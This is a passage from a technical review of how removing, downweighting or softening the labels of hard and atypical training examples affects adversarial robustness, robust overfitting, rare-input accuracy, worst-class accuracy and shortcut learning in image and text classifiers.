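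At a limit of 2/255, however, training on the hardest images gave a robust accuracy of 22.54%, so these images contain something that helps against weak attacks. This does not fit well with the assumption in Lee and colleagues' theory that hard examples have no robust feature, unless "robust" refers only to attacks of a particular size.

They also gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

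| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with their labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Kept with random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Replacing the labels with random ones lowered clean accuracy by 4.51 points but robust accuracy by only 0.40 points, so the correct labels of these images contributed almost nothing to robustness. Removing the images gave higher clean and robust accuracy than mislabelling them.

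### A comparison with random removal

Lee and colleagues compared removing hard images with removing easy ones, but not with removing images at random. Dong and colleagues made that comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with images of 64 by 64 pixels. They deleted increasing shares of each training set, either at random or starting with the images that had the lowest learning stability, and trained a new network each time. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that needs no tuning.

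Random removal quickly lowered robust accuracy. Removing the least stable images first lowered it by less than one point, even with up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet deleted. The size of the training set cannot explain this difference, because random removal reduced it just as much.

This is strong evidence that unstable images contribute little to robust accuracy, but there is less evidence that they reduce it. The table shows results from Dong and colleagues, who deleted the least stable 20% of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network than Lee and colleagues used. "PGD" means standard adversarial training with PGD attacks. The limit shown is the one used in training, and all tests used a limit of 8/255.

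| Training method and limit | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 83.92% → 82.26% | 48.12% → 48.24% |
| PGD, 12/255 | 76.08% → 77.85% | 48.95% → 49.22% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 81.73% → 78.16% | 48.18% → 49.35% |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 76.56% → 73.53% | 45.40% → 46.85% |

Robust accuracy rose in every row, but by barely a tenth of a percentage point in the first row. With TRADES at 8/255, the network correctly classified 117 more of the 10,000 test images under attack, but misclassified 357 more when they were not attacked.

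Dong and colleagues varied the depth of a WideResNet and found that the gain from deleting the least stable 20% of training examples shrank as the network grew. Removal lowered the robust accuracy of their largest network, which had 34 layers. They reason that small networks have more difficulty learning to be robust. Mohri and colleagues' theory of linear networks similarly predicts that a model with enough capacity can learn from useful data without having to discard the rest.

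Removal also narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training. With only the most stable 10% of images, the two gave similar clean accuracy, partly because removal lowers it so much for ordinary training. In a separate comparison, ordinary training on the less stable half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training on the more stable half. Dong and colleagues regard removal as a way to study adversarial training, and advise against using it as a competing defence because it lowers clean accuracy.

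### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a network can usually keep fitting its training images without becoming much less accurate on the test set. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports a different pattern in adversarial training, called robust overfitting. After the developer reduces the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, the robust error on the test set falls briefly, then rises as training continues. Reducing the learning rate more gradually makes the curve smoother, but the error still rises, and its minimum is higher.

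The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that was most robust on images outside the training set.

Hard training images seem to be involved in the fall in robust test accuracy during adversarial training. When Lee and colleagues reduced the learning rate at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and fall on the test set. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images stayed the same.

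Dong and colleagues eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 by deleting the least stable images. They had to delete about 30% of the images for standard adversarial training and about 50% for TRADES. When they deleted images at random instead, overfitting often remained severe no matter how many they deleted.

They suggest that the network unlearns other classes. Under attack, an ambiguous truck may take on real features of an airplane. If the network is trained to label it a truck, it may stop treating those features as signs of an airplane. To test this, they trained a robust network for another 30 epochs with attacks aimed mainly at making it answer "airplane". Robust accuracy on airplanes ended up much lower than after similar training with other targets. When they used only stable images, the choice of target made little difference.

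*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports a seemingly opposite result. Removing training data with a large loss during adversarial training left robust overfitting essentially unchanged, while removing data with a small loss eliminated it. This held across several datasets and networks.

An image may be hard by one score and easy by the other, because learning stability is measured over a whole training run and loss at a single moment. If a network misclassifies an image for 100 epochs and then memorises it, the image has low stability but a small loss, so a rule that removes small-loss data would delete it along with the easy images. This could reconcile the two results, but it is a conjecture. A developer who deletes images with a large loss late in training should not expect the benefits that Dong and colleagues found.

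The benefits of removing hard examples and stopping early also partly overlap. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, deleting the 5,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy at the end of training by 2.74 points, from 46.07% to 48.81%. When they used the best version of each network, the gain was only 0.76 points. They deleted the images at the start of training in one case and at epoch 90 in the other, which may explain some of the difference. A network that trained on all the images and stopped early reached 51.80%, so early stopping alone raised robust accuracy more than removal alone.

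### Robustness overestimation

A network can also seem more robust than it is because the attack used to test it is too weak. Dong and colleagues call this robustness overestimation and measure it as the difference between robust accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. Their network trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set scored 52.07% under ten-step PGD and 48.12% under AutoAttack, a difference of almost four points.

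Deleting the least stable images shrank the gap between robust accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack, while deleting images at random hardly changed it. In five repeated runs, deleting the least stable 20% of images seemed to lower robust accuracy by about two points under PGD, even when the attack took 1,000 steps, but AutoAttack showed no such loss. A test that relies on PGD can therefore make removal look harmful when it is not.

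Lee and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. They deleted the hardest 10% of images from four datasets and trained models on each dataset with two methods, which gave eight comparisons at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy rose in all eight under adaptive auto attack, but in only four under PGD.

Giving hard images more weight can have the opposite effect. GAIRAT, a variant of adversarial training, gives more weight to images that an attack can cause the model to misclassify in a few steps. In tests by Dong and colleagues, its accuracy was 59.51% under ten-step PGD, well above that of standard adversarial training, but only 32.34% under AutoAttack.

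The overestimation seems to come from ambiguous images in classes that resemble each other. Dong and colleagues started with 10,000 stable images and added unstable airplanes and ships, both of which often appear against blue backgrounds. This greatly increased the difference between the two attacks, mostly on ships. Adding only unstable airplanes, or unstable airplanes and horses, had a much smaller effect. The researchers suspect that when similar images have different labels, the loss changes so irregularly around them that PGD cannot find the most damaging direction.

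### Atypical examples and the accuracy of typical ones

Xu and colleagues, in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, divided the training images by memorisation value instead of difficulty. They called images with values above 0.15 atypical and those below 0.02 typical. About 40% of CIFAR-100 is atypical by this definition, compared with just over 10% of CIFAR-10.

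They adversarially trained networks on all the typical CIFAR-100 images plus none, 20% or all of the atypical ones, then tested them on typical images. Without atypical training images, a ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 92% and a robust accuracy of 52%. Adding all of them lowered these to 85% and 44%. The smaller training set gave the better result even though more data normally helps, so the experiment needs no random-removal control to rule out an effect of dataset size.

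Ordinary training showed no such harm. On CIFAR-100, adding all the atypical images even slightly raised clean accuracy on typical ones.

Xu and colleagues think the harm comes from atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. If a network learns to call everything with those features a plate, it can no longer tell plates from apples. They suggest that this matters more in adversarial training because the network relies on features that are meaningful to people, such as roundness, which the plate and the apple share.

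As further evidence, they measured the distance between a network's internal representations of different classes, and report that the average fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they added all the atypical images. But the formula they print measures similarity. If they used it as printed, the drop means the classes moved further apart, which would count against their explanation.

The atypical group also mixes valid rare images with mislabelled ones. Xu and colleagues assume that CIFAR-100 contains few or no wrong labels, but Feldman and Zhang found label errors among images with high memorisation values. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* criticises the field for treating atypical examples and noise as one group. Some of the harm could therefore come from label errors, which a developer could correct without deleting valid rare images.

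Fitting the atypical training images raised the networks' clean accuracy on similar test images to about 40%. Robust accuracy on those test images stayed at about 10% throughout, even though the networks learned to withstand attacks on between 80% and nearly 100% of the atypical training images.

Early stopping has much the same effect as removing hard examples: it raises robust accuracy on typical images and lowers clean accuracy on atypical ones. Xu and colleagues trained a network on all of CIFAR-100 and compared two versions of it. The most robust version, from earlier in training, had a clean accuracy of 90.6% on typical test images and 29.5% on atypical ones, and a robust accuracy of 59.0% on typical images. The version with the best overall clean accuracy, from later in training, had 88.3%, 40.1% and 51.0%, respectively.

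### Giving harmful examples less weight

Xu and colleagues designed benign adversarial training to avoid this trade. It keeps every image but gives less weight to those most likely to cause confusion. If an image is atypical and the network misclassifies it under attack, its loss is multiplied by

w = exp(−α q)

where q is the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class, and α controls how strongly the method reduces the weight. Every other image has a weight of 1. If the network is 80% sure that an attacked plate is an apple, the plate's weight is 0.45 with α = 1 and 0.20 with α = 2. An atypical image that the network misclassifies with less confidence keeps more of its weight.

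The method also adds a second loss term that trains the network to represent typical images of the same class similarly and those of different classes differently.

The table compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. One comes from benign adversarial training with α = 1, and the other is the most robust version of a network from standard adversarial training. The overall robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

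| Measure | Standard adversarial training, stopped early | Benign adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all images | 56.9% | 59.5% |
| Clean accuracy, typical images | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| Clean accuracy, atypical images | 29.5% | 36.3% |
| Robust accuracy, all images | 23.6% | 24.3% |

The method mainly improves clean accuracy, especially on atypical images. Xu and colleagues say that it hardly improves overall robustness on networks of this size. With a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.0% and robust accuracy from 22.5% to 24.8%.

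They did not compare the method with deleting the same images, so it is unclear whether the method works better than removal. Using it on a new dataset also takes a lot of compute, because it needs memorisation values, which Feldman and Zhang had to estimate by training thousands of networks.

### Softening the labels of hard images

Lee and colleagues' alternative is difficulty-proportional label smoothing. Ordinarily, a network is trained to give the recorded class a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers this target and divides the remainder among the other classes, so that the network has less reason to memorise the image. Lee and colleagues lower it further for harder images:

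target for the recorded class = 1 − (1 − λ) s

where s is the image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the target for the hardest image. With λ = 0.5, the hardest CIFAR-10 image has a target of 0.5 for its recorded class and about 0.056 for each of the other nine. An image with a difficulty of 0.4 has a target of 0.8 for its recorded class, and the easiest image keeps a target of 1.

They compared this directly with removal. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack, for standard adversarial training at 8/255. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes. "Uniform smoothing" means the same amount of smoothing for every image.

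| Dataset | No change | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.19% / 51.80% | 86.44% / 52.56% | 86.96% / 51.99% | 87.13% / 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.88% / 27.36% | 62.28% / 28.05% | 63.02% / 27.67% | 62.95% / 29.33% |
| SVHN | 92.96% / 35.20% | 92.68% / 40.87% | 92.65% / 38.44% | 92.94% / 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 66.95% / 33.12% | 66.75% / 33.15% | 66.90% / 32.05% | 66.16% / 34.75% |

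Smoothing by difficulty gave higher robust accuracy than removal on all four datasets, and the same was true with TRADES. Clean accuracy was also higher in seven of the eight comparisons. On CIFAR-10, smoothing outperformed removing 10,000 images on both measures, and it improved robust accuracy on both easy and hard classes.

Lee and colleagues adjusted λ for each dataset and training method, but always removed 10% of the images in this comparison. Part of the advantage may come from that extra tuning.

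The size of the gain on SVHN also depended on the attack. Smoothing by difficulty raised robust accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, or almost 24 points, but the gain under the stronger attack was 6.81 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the PGD result resembles gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become less useful to an attacker without the network becoming much harder to fool.

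Another experiment may help explain why soft labels work better than deletion. It kept the original labels but reduced the weight of hard images in the loss. On CIFAR-10, this gave a clean accuracy of 86.10% and a robust accuracy of 53.20%, both lower than with smoothing. A smaller weight still trains the network towards certainty, only more slowly, whereas a soft label lets it learn that a blurry cat is probably a cat.

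Other methods also improve robustness without deleting data. Lee and colleagues combined knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of other networks, with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters from different points in training. This combination reached a clean accuracy of 88.28% and a robust accuracy of 53.49% on CIFAR-10. Smoothing by difficulty combined with weight averaging reached 87.14% clean and 55.91% robust accuracy. A method that trained on a million extra generated images reached a robust accuracy of 57.26%, which smoothing by difficulty raised to 57.81%. Given these alternatives, there is little reason to remove hard examples for robust accuracy alone.

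### Removing only a few hundred images

Azizmalayeri, Zarei and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Centric Approach for Improving Adversarial Training*, removed far fewer images. They divided the training set into four parts and scored the images in each part with a network trained on the other three, so no network scored an image it could have memorised. They then deleted the images whose labels received the lowest probability and trained a new network on the rest. Clean accuracy stayed between 82.05% and 84.49% on CIFAR-10 and between 91.75% and 93.48% on SVHN. The table shows robust accuracy and its change, in percentage points, from the network trained on all the images.

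| Images removed | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | SVHN, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.42% | 83.21% |
| 100 | 49.02% (+0.60) | 87.23% (+4.02) |
| 200 | 47.06% (−1.36) | 86.51% (+3.30) |
| 300 | 49.52% (+1.10) | 88.51% (+5.30) |
| 400 | 48.72% (+0.30) | 84.85% (+1.64) |
| 500 | 49.74% (+1.32) | 84.82% (+1.61) |
| 600 | 49.03% (+0.61) | 78.48% (−4.73) |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues emphasise the best results, which came from removing 500 CIFAR-10 images and 300 SVHN images. But the results vary erratically with the number removed. Removing 200 CIFAR-10 images lowered robust accuracy by 1.36 points, almost exactly as much as removing 500 raised it.

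Much of this could be chance. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 training without removing anything, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.54 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so a gain of 1.32 points as the best of six attempts is not especially surprising. By the same standard, Dong and colleagues' gain of 0.12 points with standard adversarial training is indistinguishable from zero.

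The SVHN figures vary too much for this explanation, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues' network scored suspiciously high under PGD, at 83.21% before they removed any examples. Lee and colleagues' network scored 52.88% under PGD at the same limit, and only 35.20% under the stronger attack. The networks and training settings differed, but a difference of 30 points suggests that PGD often failed against Azizmalayeri and colleagues' network. If so, the changes from one row to the next may partly reflect how well PGD worked.

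They also tried keeping the hard images but leaving them unperturbed. After each epoch, they identified the 100 hardest images and trained on them without an attack in the next. Robust accuracy on SVHN was 88.58%, slightly higher than the 88.28% they obtained by leaving those images out of the next epoch. On CIFAR-10 it was 48.44%, no better than standard adversarial training, while leaving the images out gave 49.66%. They attribute the difference to CIFAR-10 images so poor that training on them can do harm even when they are unperturbed.

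### Keeping only the easy images

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, approach the question from the other side and choose a small set of easy images to keep. Their score is the average input gradient norm, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in an image's pixels:

score(x) = (1/N) Σₜ ‖∇ₓ Lₜ(x, y)‖₂

where Lₜ is the loss at epoch t and N is the number of epochs. Their method, EasyCore, keeps the images with the lowest scores.

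In one experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way on the easiest 60% of CIFAR-10 and another on a random 60%, a comparison missing from Liu and colleagues' work on ordinary training. The network trained on easy images was more robust on easy images, in both the training set and the test set. However, the attack was weak, with a perturbation limit only a tenth of the usual 8/255.

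With TRADES, training on the subset chosen by EasyCore led to robust accuracy up to 5% higher than training on subsets chosen by other methods. This comparison is only between subsets, and most of the other methods aim to preserve clean accuracy, so it is not evidence that the easy images are better than the full training set. It suggests that a developer who has to discard much of the data to save computing time, and cares mainly about robust accuracy, should keep the easy images.

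### Small photographs and per-pixel attacks

All these experiments used small photographs, mostly 32 by 32 pixels and at most 96 by 96, in STL-10. At these sizes, an image may be hard to recognise only because it has too few pixels. A larger photograph of an unusual bird, for example, might contain details that a network could use even under attack, and would then no longer be a hard example.

Nearly all the attacks were also of one kind, those that limit how much each pixel can change. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* also tested attacks that limit the total size of the perturbation, and found the same pattern of overfitting. But Lee, Dong, Xu and Azizmalayeri and their colleagues did not test their networks on natural changes such as fog, blur or sensor noise, so their gains in robust accuracy do not indicate whether removal would help a camera in bad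 weather.

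## What the removed examples were worth on rare inputs

Removing hard examples usually lowers clean accuracy, and Feldman's theory predicts that most of the loss falls on rare inputs that resemble the deleted examples. Feldman and Zhang tested this on individual images. Other researchers have measured the loss for whole classes and for minority groups within a class.

### Training images that help with a single test image

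On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images contributed more to test accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though they included outliers and label errors. Feldman and Zhang think random removal does less harm because most randomly chosen images are easy and add nothing.

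The difference of 0.8 points amounts to about 400 of the 50,000 test images. To find out which test images depend on which training images, Feldman and Zhang estimated the influence of each training image i on each test image j:

infl(i, j) = Pr[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ | h trained on S] − Pr[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ | h trained on S without i]

A training image's influence on a test image is calculated like its memorisation value, except that accuracy is measured on the test image instead of the training image. A pair of training and test images was kept if both had the same label, the training image's memorisation value was at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15.

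| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in a pair | Share of the test set | Test images that depend on only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

In most pairs, a person can see why training on one image helps the network classify the other. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and these mostly showed very similar objects in unrelated photographs. Both images tended to be unusual for their class. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of the network, their method still produced 457 pairs on CIFAR-100, but most of those looked nothing alike, so the way they chose the pairs does not by itself explain the resemblance.

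They then deleted every CIFAR-100 training image that belonged to a pair, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, and compared networks trained with and without them over 100 runs. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That is about 254 extra errors on the whole test set, about 238 of them among the 888 images and only about 16 among the other 9,112.

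The near-duplicates exaggerate this loss, because a deployed system will rarely receive an almost exact copy of a training image. But most pairs came from unrelated photographs, so duplicates are unlikely to explain all of the loss. Feldman and Zhang did not attack their networks, so they measured the accuracy lost through removal but not any effect on adversarial robustness. Xu and colleagues found that atypical images similarly improved clean accuracy in adversarial training, but hardly improved robust accuracy.

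### Rare examples in new combinations

A rare training example can also help with inputs that resemble it only in part. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* describes a task in which a network sees three images at once and predicts the sum of their values. Most of the images were MNIST digits. The researchers added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and assigned them values from 0 to 9. Each character appeared only once in the training data. Every test input contained two of these characters, a combination the network had never seen.

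Each network was trained twice, once in a way that let it memorise the training data and once with strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to prevent memorisation. The table gives the loss on the test inputs.

| How the network combines the three images | With memorisation | Without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up three separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on separately extracted features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
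| Two-layer network on separately extracted features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer on | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorisation helped greatly when the network processed each image separately, but hardly at all when it mixed the images from the start. The paper also proves a version of this for linear models. If a test input combines t rare features that each appeared once in training, the expected loss is at most about σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the label noise.

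Ten characters form 45 pairs, and a network that never learns one of the characters will probably fail on the nine pairs that contain it. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about removal, because the researchers did not delete any characters, and weight decay may have weakened the networks in other ways. The test also reused the same ten drawings, so it measured whether the networks could recombine rare images, not whether they could recognise new ones of the same kind.

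### Why one example's value depends on the others

Suppose a dataset contains two similar photographs of a rare bird, and a network needs only one of them to recognise the species. Deleting either one alone does no harm, so each seems worthless, but deleting both leaves the network unable to recognise the bird. A filter that scores examples one at a time can therefore underestimate the harm of deleting many at once.

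In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) found that the ranking of whole groups of examples can reverse in this way. They scored training examples by EL2N and by a forgetting score, which counts how often a network learns an example and then gets it wrong again. They deleted the easiest, lowest-scoring examples first and kept retraining on what was left until almost nothing remained. For comparison, they repeated this with the hardest examples deleted first, and with examples deleted at random.

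When the labels were correct, deleting up to about 40% of CIFAR-10 or 90% of MNIST caused almost no loss of accuracy. Up to that point, deleting by score was only about two percentage points better than deleting at random on CIFAR-10, and less than that on MNIST. Starting with the hardest examples instead of the easiest made little difference. These are average accuracies, so they could hide a large loss on a few rare images.

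When very few examples remained, networks trained on the supposedly least important ones did better than networks trained on the most important ones, and networks trained on a random selection did better than both. An ordinary picture of a cat is redundant among thousands of others but valuable when only a handful of cat pictures are left.

Label errors changed the ranking too. Freese and Theunissen gave 30% of the training examples random wrong labels, and these examples tended to receive the highest difficulty scores. Deleting the easiest examples first therefore left a training set full of errors, and accuracy collapsed. Deleting the hardest first initially raised accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, EL2N used this way did about as well as an ideal ranking, in which every mislabeled example is removed before any correctly labeled one. It would probably do less well with label errors made by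 people.

Paul and colleagues found that the amount of remaining data matters even when the labels are uncorrupted. When they discarded 60% of the data, mostly easy examples, accuracy improved if they also dropped the very highest-scoring examples, but this improvement disappeared when they discarded only 50%. They suggest that with enough data, keeping the high-scoring examples does not hurt accuracy and may improve it.

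### High average accuracy with failing classes

Data pruning usually means deleting training examples to save computing time. Many pruning methods delete easy examples and keep hard ones, which is the opposite of what a corner-case filter does. They can still remove examples the model needs to learn a particular class. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) measured accuracy on each class after pruning with several popular methods.

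Dynamic Uncertainty, a pruning method, keeps the images for which the probability of the correct class fluctuates most during training. It had arguably the best average accuracy in two of the set-ups tested, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, but very low accuracy on the worst class. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes completely. It also removed more images from classes that the network already classified poorly. This may be because the probability of the correct class stays low for an image that the network always misclassifies, so it fluctuates as little as it does for an easy image.

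Vysogorets and colleagues' own method, DRoP, gives each class a quota based on its error rate, then deletes images at random within the class. If the developer wants to keep a share d of the whole dataset, the share kept of class k is

dₖ = d (1 − rₖ) / Z

where rₖ is the accuracy on class k in a separate validation set, and Z is the average error rate, weighted by class size. Suppose two classes have 500 images each, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, and the developer wants to keep half the data. Z is 0.25, so DRoP keeps 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one, or 100 and 400 images. If a quota comes out above 100%, DRoP keeps the whole class and shares the excess among the others.

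An example shows why this helps. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed on a single feature, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviations 0.5 and 1. The cut-off with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. If the developer randomly deletes half of the narrow class, the best cut-off for the remaining data misclassifies 9.1% of each. The average error rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%, but the error on the worse class falls by three points. Deleting the most typical examples of both classes also removes more of the narrow class, but it barely moves the cut-off. The benefit so depends on deleting at random within each class as well as on the quotas.

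On CIFAR-100, DRoP deleted half the training set and raised one network's worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by just under six percentage points. It improved the worst class by removing mostly images from easy classes. A filter that deletes the hardest images overall, like the one Lee and colleagues used, takes more from the hard classes.

### Pruning that changes during training

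In *RCAP*, Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026) compared eight pruning methods on six datasets. Some choose a fixed subset before training. Others, including the paper's own method, RCAP, choose a new subset for every epoch, so an example left out of one epoch can return in the next.

The table shows average and worst-class accuracy for models trained on half of ImageNet or a tenth of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The iNaturalist photographs fall into 13 groups, which range in size from 381 to 196,613 images. TDDS and CCS select a fixed subset by score, while RS2 draws a random subset for each epoch.

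| Method | ImageNet, average | ImageNet, worst class | iNaturalist, average | iNaturalist, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 84.47% | 20.67% | 83.62% | 69.66% |
| TDDS, fixed subset | 78.78% | 0% | 63.19% | 0% |
| CCS, fixed subset | 74.78% | 0% | 79.74% | 56.64% |
| DRoP, fixed subset | 71.78% | 0% | 78.32% | 65.14% |
| RS2, changing subset | 84.31% | 19.33% | 70.34% | 0.69% |
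| RCAP, changing subset | 84.37% | 24.00% | 82.97% | 68.49% |

On ImageNet, every method with a fixed subset kept an average accuracy above 70% while misclassifying every test image in at least one class. On iNaturalist, networks trained on random subsets averaged 70.34% but almost completely failed on the worst class. These averages look tolerable for networks trained on so little data.

The zeros matter more than the small differences between the successful methods. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so RCAP's advantage over training on all the data amounts to fewer than two additional correct images in the worst class.

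DRoP's failure on ImageNet is surprising, because Vysogorets and colleagues also tested it there and reported better results on the worst class than with the full dataset. One possible explanation is the quota formula, which gives a class a quota of zero, and so deletes it, if the network makes no validation errors on that class. Hassan and colleagues built their ImageNet classifier on a strong pretrained network, which makes perfect validation scores more likely, but they do not investigate this possibility.

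RCAP selects more images from classes with a high total loss and, within each class, favours images with a high loss. It also caps the loss it uses to choose images, because a very high loss may indicate a label error. A suspicious image can still appear in training, but it cannot dominate the selection. RCAP's results therefore support using hard examples selectively, but do not show that a developer can safely delete the unused ones.

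### Minority groups within a class

Class quotas do not protect a minority within a class. In the training set of Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, 95% of the waterbird pictures have a water background and 95% of the landbird pictures have a land background. A network can classify most of these pictures correctly from the background, but it will then misclassify many waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Researchers call such a misleading cue a spurious correlation, or a shortcut.

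Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied subsets of ten datasets with known shortcuts. They measured the strength of a shortcut by

B(y, a) = P(a | y) / P(a)

where y is a class and a is a feature such as a water background. About 23% of the birds in the training set are waterbirds, so about 26% of all the pictures have a water background. For waterbirds and water, B is therefore about 0.95 / 0.26, or 3.7. If backgrounds were unrelated to classes, it would be 1.

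Some difficulty scores tend to be higher for images from minority groups. Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked images by score and measured average precision, which is high when minority images appear near the top. On Waterbirds, the forgetting score reached 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking. EL2N was also well above random on all five datasets in their main comparison. Deleting the images with the highest EL2N scores would therefore tend to remove waterbirds on land and strengthen the shortcut.

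Scores based on distances between images in a pretrained network carried much less risk of singling out the minority. On a dataset of cars that often appear with particular objects, ranking images by distance from the class centre identified the minority with an average precision of 5.2%, against 5.0% for a random ranking. On simpler datasets, such as coloured MNIST digits, these scores did single out the minority.

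Keeping the difficult examples can weaken a shortcut in the data, but Dharmasiri and colleagues found that this did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. Subsets with similar average accuracy differed greatly in worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy was especially misleading for very small subsets. When they trained on small random samples of Waterbirds, it stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

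### When removing hard examples helps a minority

There is also good evidence that removing hard examples can improve worst-group accuracy. NC State (2025) announced a pruning technique by its researchers Varun Mulchandani and Jung-Eun Kim that removes a small part of the training data to stop a model from relying on a shortcut.

Mulchandani and Kim first tested which examples teach a network the shortcut. They drew a line across 100 training images (0.2% of the training set) from one CIFAR-10 class, and across test images from another class. The network learned to ignore the line when they had marked the easiest training images, and confused almost none of the test images with the first class, but it confused almost all of them when they had marked the hardest. When the object in a training image is hard to recognise, the line offers an easier way to reduce the loss, whereas when the object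 is easy to recognise, the network can classify the image without it.

They found the same pattern in CelebA, a set of face photographs. In their training set, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did, so the network tended to classify women with glasses as men. Deleting the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Deleting up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not help.

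A developer could get this benefit without knowing about the glasses. Mulchandani and Kim also deleted the hardest images in each class, whether or not the person wore glasses, and this too improved accuracy on women with glasses. It worked because the shortcut was fairly weak, so the images of men with glasses were spread evenly from easy to hard.

On Waterbirds the shortcut is much stronger, and the hardest images are mostly birds on the unusual background, so deleting them would remove the examples that contradict the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used background labels to delete hard images only from the groups with the usual background. They did the same on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" are a shortcut to the label "contradiction".

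| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.81% → 90.93% | 98.10% → 92.48% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% → 75.88% | 82.8% → 81.07% |

The claim in NC State's announcement that the technique works "without causing significant adverse effects" is reasonable for MultiNLI, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by more than five points. The researchers also deleted enough Waterbirds images to make the two classes equal in size, which may account for part of the gain.

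These results are compatible with Feldman and Zhang's, because the deleted examples had different effects on other inputs. Training on an unusual CIFAR-100 image often helped the network classify a similar test image correctly. Training on hard photographs of men with glasses led to errors on women with glasses, and after those photographs were deleted, the network could still learn what men look like from thousands of others. The deletion therefore helped a different group from the one in the deleted photographs. A difficulty score alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a developer needs to check accuracy on the groups that a shortcut might affect.

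*Better than Balancing* uses data attribution, which estimates how individual training examples affect a model's predictions, to find the examples that contribute most to a shortcut. Removing those examples reduced the bias of the final classifier.

A developer also has to retrain the network from scratch after the deletion. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports tests on three datasets of two alternatives that need less computation. One continued training for 70 epochs without the examples that contained the shortcut, and the other estimated how the parameters would have changed without those examples. Both left the networks about as dependent on the shortcut as before.

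### Deleting easy examples to remove a shortcut

Another way to weaken a shortcut is to delete examples that a model can classify too easily. Sachdeva (2021) studied this on SNLI in *We Need to Talk About Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. As in MultiNLI, the word "not" often occurs with the label "contradiction".

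Sachdeva used AFLite, a filter that deletes the examples it identifies as containing such shortcuts, and kept about 92,000 sentence pairs. Models trained on the filtered data did better on pairs from other sources but were easier to attack. The attack replaced words with plausible alternatives until the model changed its answer, and Sachdeva counted how many attempts this took. Sachdeva also compared the filtered data with random samples of the same size, so the smaller dataset alone does not explain the loss of robustness.

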